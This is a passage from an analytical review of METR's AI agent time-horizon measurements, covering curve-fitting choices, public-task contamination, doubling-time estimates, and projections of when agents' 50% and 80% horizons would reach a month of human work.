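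Including the time people spend reading instructions also lengthens the estimated doubling time. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Witkin cites this as proof that the human times are inflated. But five minutes of reading doubles the length of a task with five minutes of work and adds under 2% to a five-hour task, so removing it would stretch the range of human times and shorten the doubling time. The staff also found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, which has no effect on the slope if that share is similar on long and short tasks.

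### Fitting a different curve

An agent's failures on trivial tasks can make its measured horizon longer. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there weigh heavily in the fit. They flatten the curve, which can then cross 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, but its measured horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

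Barry then tried eleven alternatives to METR's fit. One caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, one gives all models the same slope, and another averages results across tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, but 80% horizons often rose. These differences are all well within METR's confidence intervals.

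Barry compared the methods by hiding one task family at a time and using each method to predict the hidden results. The version with one slope for all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for every model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

The penalty term that METR removed in March 2026 had also made the trend slightly steeper, because it tended to shorten weak models' horizons and lengthen strong models'. Removing it changes the newest models' horizons by up to about a third of a doubling, which is small relative to a trend of many doublings but noticeable when comparing two recent models.

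Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these decisions, often a factor of two in either direction. Parts of the curve are based on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that then included the best models' horizons. The topics of these tasks are public, so a lab could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

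Witkin also objects that some tasks have solutions online. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in the 2025 suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Barry checked part of this by refitting the curves without the tasks METR has published. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the refit left out the five RE-Bench tasks, on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation problems, so Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate. The test does not show whether models had seen solutions to METR's private tasks elsewhere.

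### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

METR's plot gives every doubling of human time the same height, wherever it falls on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether this is justified in October 2026, using two new statistical models. The simpler one replaces METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

- α is the agent's ability.
- β is a slope shared by all agents.
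- f converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty for AI.

METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can take almost any shape as long as it never falls. All agents share the same f, so data from every agent help determine its shape. Barry had also tried splines, fitting a separate one for each agent, but they did not predict better.

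The other model uses item response theory and gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The fit now allows two tasks that each take people an hour to differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family to be harder or easier together. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the agents that attempted it. It also accounts for repeated runs on one task, which tend to end the same way.

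Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both models beat the best METR-style fit, Barry's version with a shared slope, on all 12 accuracy measures. The advantage came largely from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era. For most individual agents, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

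The improvement comes from the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where f is nearly flat. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length. On METR's plot, however, a rise from 4 to 15 minutes looks almost as large as a rise from one hour to four. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizon estimates for agents in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

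This is less of a problem for the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into time, and rescaled them to fit METR's axis. The points almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them better than the new horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The old and new curves also nearly agree for the strongest agents, which are the starting point for any forecast.

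Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given, so their results don't measure the errors in the baselines. They also have no data beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite, and a work-month is two and a half doublings longer. If f is also flat between 30 hours and a work-month, agents whose ability grows at a constant rate will cross that range quickly. If f is steep there, their horizons will grow more slowly than the trend predicts. A straight-line fit to the existing tasks cannot distinguish between these cases.

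## How fast have time horizons been doubling?

From 2019 to early 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. Estimates of the doubling time that use only models from 2023 or later are mostly between three and five months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year, while METR's latest estimate, 3.6 months, multiplies it by ten.

| Estimate published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
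|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
| 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| August 2025 | January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards, on Time Horizon 1.1 | about 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Early 2026 | 2024 and 2025, on Time Horizon 1.1 | about 4 months | 8 times |
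| Early 2026 | 2025 only, on Time Horizon 1.1 | about 3 months | 16 times |
| November 2026 | public models up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues already saw hints of faster growth when they calculated the 207-day figure. When they left out SWAA, the set of one-step questions, and used only models from 2023 to 2025, horizons grew about 20% faster than over the whole period. With 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days. The newest model in the paper, o3, was also well above the long-run trend line. A model that followed the trend would land that high by chance only about 0.6% of the time. They kept seven months as their main result but added that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

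Soon after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The post also recalls arguments for expecting much faster progress in 2025 because of a large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. By those arguments, the best horizon might have reached 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The post concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

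METR updated its own estimate in January 2026 using the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, on which the horizons of models from 2023 onwards doubled about every 131 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the update, says it confirms the earlier hint, which rested on only six data points. The post gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone.

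The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues. Some coverage of that report can confuse readers about what changed. Newsroom America, for example, says METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but that was the pace of recent models on the plot. The paper that introduced the plot gave seven months.

### The measured horizons

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Suite and changes |
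|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1.1; 5 minutes on 1.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | 1.0; METR earlier gave 92 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1.1; 14 hours 30 minutes before a correction |
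| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 2 |

Several of these figures changed although the models stayed the same. When GPT-5 came out, METR's figure for o3, which tdo listed next to GPT-5's result, was 1 hour 32 minutes. The paper gives 110 minutes, which is 20% longer. METR first published 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered it to just under 12 in March 2026, when it removed the mistaken penalty on steep curves.

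The change of task suite mattered most for weaker models. METR estimated the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at 9 minutes on the original suite and 4 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. The lower starting point makes growth look faster in any trend that begins in 2023.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best agents were failing too few tasks for METR to measure them well. The 1.1 suite had no task longer than 30 hours and, by Cotra's count, only 19 longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

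To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point. If an agent passed every task, no finite horizon would fit best, because a longer one would always make the results more probable. Opus 4.6 failed some tasks, but its estimated horizon depended on failures in a few long ones. If a random sample used to compute METR's confidence intervals leaves out the task families that an agent fails, the fitted curve can cross 50% well beyond the longest task in the suite.

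This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is a little under half the central estimate, while the upper bound is more than five times that estimate and more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

With so few long tasks, a handful of them can also account for most of the apparent progress between two models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 2.5 times as long. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of under two months. But much of that gain came from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which Barry compared the two models in a note for METR:

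| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to chat, using reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Write a program in Rust that gets a language model to solve coding problems | 25% | 100% |
| Choose the best model size and training length | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's scrambled word table | 50% | 100% |

Barry's figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, which excludes the public tasks, would put the doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at a little over four months. The comparison is rough because the Opus 4.5 figure comes from the older suite and includes public tasks. Even so, it shows that the gap between two neighbouring models is weak evidence of the doubling time.

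Lee warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended with that model.

### Time Horizon 2

Newsroom America reports that the new task suite in METR's Time Horizon 2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgment. The 27-hour horizon applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

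Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In Time Horizon 1.1, 29% were estimates. Cost alone makes baselines hard to collect for such long tasks. At METR's 2025 pay rates, one 100-hour attempt would cost $5,000 to $10,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, three successful baselines would take six attempts and cost up to $60,000 per task.

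The new results continue the old series because both are expressed in hours of human work. But the two suites are comparable only if an estimated hour on the new tasks is equivalent to a measured hour on the old ones, and METR's earlier estimates were sometimes off by a factor of four or more.

The published figures from before and after the change don't fit a 3.6-month doubling time well. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from then, the longest would have been around 70 hours by late November, not 27. Going from 12 hours to 27 in that time is a doubling time of about eight months.

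Progress could have slowed during 2026, but that would be hard to reconcile with METR's own doubling time. The old suite may have overstated Opus 4.6's horizon. The doubling time is about five months if that horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, Barry's figure after correcting for noise in the human times, and about four months if it was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. A line from the last reliable point on one suite to the first point on the next is therefore a poor way to estimate the current pace.

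Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, a little short of the "work week" in some headlines. Faisal attributes that description to The Information, a technology news site.

### Has growth really sped up?

There is good reason to doubt a faster doubling time, because anyone who chooses the window after seeing the data can usually find a stretch of fast growth, and short windows are much more sensitive to errors. If the last horizon is wrong by a factor of two, a seven-month doubling time measured over six years becomes 6.4 or 7.7 months, but a 3.6-month doubling time measured over one year becomes 2.8 or 5.1 months.

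Estimates of the doubling time for 2024 differ, even on the same benchmark. Kwa and colleagues found 143 days for that year's models, while ryan_greenblatt later put it at about 185 days. Time horizons would grow 5.9-fold a year at the first rate and 3.9-fold at the second.

The change of tasks also explains part of the speed-up. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 originally had a horizon of 9 minutes, later revised to 4. Opus 4.5, which came out two years later, has a horizon of about five hours. The doubling time between the two models is 4.7 months using GPT-4's original figure and 3.9 months using the revised one. The revision matters less than it seems to, because both figures lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. A trend that starts in 2023 therefore starts in the range where horizons are least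 meaningful.

But these effects are too small to turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one. Even with the original figure for GPT-4, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months over those two years. The acceleration also probably does not depend on using human time as the unit, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores track METR's horizons almost exactly.

Errors in the human times would have to be very large to produce the speed-up. On the 2025 paper's trend line, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, the horizon in November 2026 would be about 7 hours, while METR's figure is 27 hours, nearly four times as long. If progress had stayed on that line, METR would have to be overstating the length of its long tasks, relative to its short ones, by a factor of almost four. Individual estimates can be that far off, but these errors would all have to be in the same direction. ErnestScribbler's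 reanalysis also makes random error an unlikely explanation.

Another advantage of this comparison over the short-window estimates is that Kwa and colleagues published their line before anyone had built the later models, so nobody could have chosen it to make those models look good.

### Epoch AI's test

The strongest evidence that something changed comes from looking beyond METR's data. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested for acceleration on four measures:

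- METR's horizons on the 1.1 suite, on a logarithmic scale
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index of results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which for horizons means a constant doubling time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The others were curves that bend upwards more gently, a line with a single break, and a separate line for each of two types of model.

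Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted new data, because a flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated. Its main score was the average error on results up to six months ahead. For METR's horizons, the first fit used models up to January 2024.

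Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models.

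Epoch also checked whether labs' more frequent releases could make progress look faster than it was. One version of the analysis drew a line between successive record-setting models and used a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions held under this and the other ways of selecting models.

The split between reasoning models and others makes the acceleration more believable, because it matches a known change in how labs built their models. But it doesn't identify the cause, since over the same few months labs also began using more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of written reasoning.

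Epoch can't settle the current growth rate either. On each measure alone, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. So horizons may have shifted once to a faster but steady pace, or their growth may still be speeding up.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that labs have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend. Progress on WeirdML has not been slow, however. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months.

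The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Labs have worked hard on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The faster doubling time is therefore most credible for software tasks with automatic checks, which make up nearly all of METR's earlier suites. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

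A separate result suggests that progress has accelerated further since then. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on AECI, an index Anthropic uses to track its models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain by speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the reasoning.

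The AECI result covers one company's models, and time horizons show no clear sign of a similar jump. If time horizons had also started growing 1.9 times as fast, a four-month doubling time would have fallen to about two months, well below the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026. A recent change might still not show up in a doubling time averaged over a longer period.

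## When would the trend reach a month of work?

If the best time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date on which it reaches a month depends on three numbers: the current horizon, the target and the doubling time. A horizon of h₀ that doubles every D months grows to h₀ × 2^(m / D) after m months. Setting this equal to the target and solving for m gives:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

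The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. On an exponential trend, each doubling takes the same amount of time, so going from 80 hours to 160 takes as long as going from one hour to two.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its horizon was 110 minutes. A work-month is 10,020 minutes, which is about 6.5 doublings longer (log₂(10,020 / 110)). If the horizon doubles every 207 days, the long-run rate Kwa and colleagues found, it will reach a month after 1,347 days, in late December 2028.

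The 2025 paper's central estimate is mid-2029, about half a year later than the date extrapolated from o3, because its trend line is at only about an hour in April 2025. The earlier date assumes that o3's lead over the line will last and was not just luck. Growth from o3 at the long-run rate would give a horizon of 13 hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, so the lead has grown.

### Starting again from 27 hours

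A work-month is 6.2 times as long as a 27-hour horizon, or 2.6 doublings away. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, they will reach a work-month in nine and a half months, in early September 2027. If growth falls back to one doubling every 207 days, they will take about 18 months and reach it in May 2028. Both periods start from METR's report on 20 November, but the models came out earlier, so the dates are probably a little late.

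The next table repeats the calculation with the starting horizon halved and doubled.

| Best horizon in November 2026 | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 27 hours | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 54 hours | May 2027 | October 2027 |

A twofold error in the starting horizon moves the date by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate. Switching between the two doubling times moves it by more than eight months if the 27-hour figure is right.

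The doubling time mattered even more when the target was further away. From o3, with 6.5 doublings to go, the same switch in doubling time would have moved the date by 21 months. A twofold error in o3's horizon would have moved it by only seven months, even at the slower rate, which is the same effect as a 15% error in the doubling time. From 27 hours, a twofold error in the horizon has the same effect as a 38% error in the doubling time, so the starting horizon deserves more attention now than it did in 2025.

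An error of this size is quite possible. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times, which would move the date by a little over four months at the latest pace. Most of the human times in Time Horizon 2 are also only estimates.

### The published dates

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) published the most recent detailed projection in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether organisations will use coding agents to build software that they now buy. To see how far agents' abilities might go, they fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of METR's horizons on the 1.1 suite and extended them to a work-month. One line starts with models from 2019 and the other with models from 2023. Both leave out METR's horizons above 16 hours, which are unreliable.

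ryan_greenblatt, writing on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in August 2025, did not fit a line. The post expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. One more doubling at that rate gives a month in mid-2028.

| Projection | Assumed trend | 50% horizon reaches a work-month |
|---|---|---|
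| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Models from 2019 to early 2025, doubling every 207 days | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling every 170 days after GPT-5 | Mid-2028 (one doubling after the published two-week date) |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | Models from 2019 to April 2026 | November 2028 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | Models from 2023 to April 2026, doubling every 129 days | September 2027 (April 2027 to February 2028) |

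The last two rows use the same suite and method, and differ by 14 months only because one trend line includes models from before 2023. Which one to use depends on whether the faster growth since 2023 will continue.

The November measurement is a rough test of both lines, because neither was fitted to models released after April 2026. The faster line reaches 40 hours around December 2026, so it predicts roughly 35 hours for late November. The slower line reaches 40 hours in November 2027 and predicts about 10 hours for November 2026. The measured 27 hours is between the two predictions and much closer to the faster line's. Restarting the faster line from 27 hours would delay the month-long horizon by about seven weeks, to late October 2027, which is still inside the published interval. This test assumes that the two suites are comparable.

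The interval from April 2027 to February 2028 is too narrow. Malo and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of the models, refitted the line to each, and took the middle 90% of the resulting dates. The interval therefore reflects how much the date depends on which models are in the data, but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. It also assumes that the trend will continue. They describe the result as "an extrapolation, not a forecast".

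*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post on the January 2026 update, attributes the fast pace to labs' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of the labs' spending on computing power. Such a slowdown would hardly affect the date unless it came soon. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until July 2027 and every 207 days after that. It would be about 110 hours by July and would reach 167 hours in early November, two months later than without the slowdown. If the doubling time kept changing, the date could be quite different.

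### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can check a predicted date in 2027 or 2028 yet, but several people made forecasts for the end of 2026. The table compares those forecasts with two older trends extended to November 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Best 50% horizon | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line of Kwa and colleagues | 2025 | About 7 hours | November 2026 |
| 170-day doubling from ryan_greenblatt | August 2025 | About 15 hours | November 2026 |
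| Poll of METR staff | Late 2025 | Median of about 22 hours | End of 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Median of 24 hours | End of 2026 |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | End of 2026 |
| METR's measurement on Time Horizon 2 | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | November 2026 |

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November would become about 35 hours by the end of December. The December figure is the fairer one to compare with the poll and with Cotra.

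The August 2025 assessment was too low. It predicted a slowdown because the fast growth in 2025 could have been a one-off jump with o3, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. But between GPT-5 and the 27-hour measurement, the horizon doubled every 132 days on average, close to the 135 days that the post had estimated for 2025. If it kept doubling every 132 days, the horizon would reach a month in early November 2027.

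The same author reconsidered in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been significantly better than the author expected, and then Opus 4.6 was better than expected again. The post puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. A few model releases substantially changed the author's probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 25% at the start of 2025 to 15% after GPT-5 and a little under 30% after Opus 4.6.

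METR's own staff forecast better in an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average they gave a 68% chance that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Interpolating between these gives a median of about 22 hours. Reaching that in 13 months would take three doublings, one about every four and a half months, which is much faster than the long-run trend. Only 12 people answered the question about 16 hours and 10 the one about 32, so the poll is weak evidence of how well such forecasts do in general.

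The staff also put only about a 60% chance on the question having a clear answer, because METR might not have enough long tasks to report a comparable figure by the end of 2026. METR did report a figure, but on a new task suite, so it is debatable whether it meets the poll's condition.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Both the measured 27 hours and the 35 hours that the trend implies for the end of the year fall within that range. In March, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite.

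The forecast of 100 hours by the end of December now looks about three times too high. The growth rate was probably not the problem, because going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December takes three doublings of about three and a half months each, which is close to the rate METR later reported. The starting point looks more doubtful. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months up to November's 27 hours, the best horizon in early February would have been about four and a half hours on the new suite's scale, not 12. Cotra had warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

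An error in the starting horizon affects a forecast of the horizon more visibly than a forecast of the date. If the starting horizon is three times too long, every later horizon on the trend is also three times too long, but the date is off by only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doubling times. Cotra's revised guess would put a month-long horizon at about March 2027, five or six months before the date calculated from the November measurement.

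Malo and colleagues checked this more systematically. They fitted a line only to frontier models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared its predictions with later frontier models. All eight later models had longer horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. If the line had a doubling time of seven months, the median model reached its horizon about 13 months early.

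Eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results are not independent. A frontier model usually matches or beats the one before it, so after one model jumps well above the line, the next few are likely to be above it too. A single jump in early 2025 could produce the same score as a lasting change in the growth rate. The researchers add that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the comparison.

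Forecasts that relied on the long-run trend were too low, while those that expected roughly the recent pace came close to the measured figure. The one forecast that was far too high started from a horizon that the old suite could barely measure. This record makes late 2027 a more likely date than late 2028 for reaching a month of work, provided that Time Horizon 2 is a fair continuation of the earlier suites.

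### What the date refers to

The projected date is when METR's fitted curve would show the best agent succeeding 50% of the time on tasks that take people 167 hours. METR may struggle to observe this, because it would need many reliably timed tasks that take people several weeks or more. Cotra doubted in March that METR could build enough tasks to keep up even through 2026. ryan_greenblatt also did not expect good benchmarks for horizons this long, and thought that horizons beyond about a month would lack a clear interpretation.

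The date also depends on which tasks count. Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years on large projects that need few new ideas and let an agent easily check its own work. The estimate comes partly from two big software projects on which agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, although the code quality was low. Redwood put the horizon on such work at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, where it had previously expected a factor of about four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which is enough for the horizon to have already passed a month on these projects but not on METR's tasks.

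Other evidence suggests a later date. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons directly; they are derived from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap held steady, a month-long horizon on internal work would come five doublings after one on METR's tasks, which is a year and a half at the latest pace. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

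The date also depends on who would otherwise do the work. METR's human times describe newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in the test by Kwa and colleagues. If those ratios held for long projects, an agent would need a horizon 5 to 18 times longer to do a maintainer's month of work, and would arrive 8 to 15 months later at 3.6 months per doubling. The ratios are probably smaller for long projects, because someone who spends a month on a codebase learns a lot of it along the way.

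The date is also later for anyone who needs more than a 50% success rate. On the projected date, the best agent would complete about half of the self-contained, checkable software tasks that take a newcomer 167 hours. Someone would still have to specify those tasks, check which attempts failed, and do the parts of an engineer's job that METR's task suite doesn't cover.

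## How much later is the date if agents must be more reliable?

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but that both grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. If the gap stays the same, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays any date on the trend by 2 to 2.6 doublings, enough for horizons to grow four- to sixfold. That is 7 to 9 months at the latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or 14 to 18 months at the long-run rate.

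### Has the gap changed?

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 times |
| Longest-horizon model from April 2026 | 17.4 hours (above METR's reliable range) | 3.1 hours | 5.6 times |

Opus 4.6 is the exception, and the tenfold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons probably comes mostly from the curve fitting. Its failures on trivial tasks lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one. When Barry removed those failures from the data for METR, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the gap shrank to roughly fourfold.

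Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry's noise correction raises Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes and narrows the gap to sixfold. With the same correction, three other types of curve give gaps of 5 to 5.5 times. These results suggest that the gap is still roughly fivefold to sixfold.

The two horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from one curve with only two parameters, as Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR. An agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easy tasks. Kwa called the 80% figure, which METR had included as a robustness check, "kind of an afterthought".

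### The date at 80%

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches one work-month in early September 2027. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so it reaches that length between April and June 2028. If the doubling time is 207 days, the 80% horizon reaches it in the second half of 2029. The 80% dates assume that the ratio between the two horizons is the same on Time Horizon 2 as on the older suites.

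Malo and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the 80% horizons, and their dates are later:

| Models in the trend | Work-month at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | September 2027 | September 2028 | 12 months |
| From 2019 | November 2028 | August 2030 | 21 months |

For models from 2023 onwards, a year's delay is about 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold gap. The longer trend is less favourable because its 80% horizon seems to grow more slowly than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon takes two years to go from a work-month to a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is about 6.7 months per doubling, while the 50% horizon doubles about every 5.8 months. If that difference is real, the gap will keep widening, and a fixed delay of 2 to 2.6 doublings is too short.

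### What the curve implies

The gap depends only on β, the slope of METR's logistic curve. On that curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h / t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, t₈₀. Since h is t₅₀:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = 4^(−1/β)

If the slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86 and a sixfold gap to about 0.77. If every model has the same β, the gap stays constant and horizons at every success rate have the same doubling time. Barry found that a shared slope predicts held-out results best, which supports assuming the same β for every model. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

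If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, extending the formula to 99% success, where the odds are 99 to 1, gives a 99% horizon about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. But METR has very little data on success rates that high, so this ratio depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a different shape. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would take. This chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive material decays:

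S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. The chance of success is 50% at h, 25% at 2h and about 6% at 4h. Ord found that this one-parameter model could explain the results in the 2025 paper. It assumes that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every minute of a task, so longer tasks are more likely to fail.

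Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, so the 50% horizon, h, is only about three times as long. The 99% horizon is h/69, nearly three times as long as the logistic curve predicts.

### What happened to the half-life

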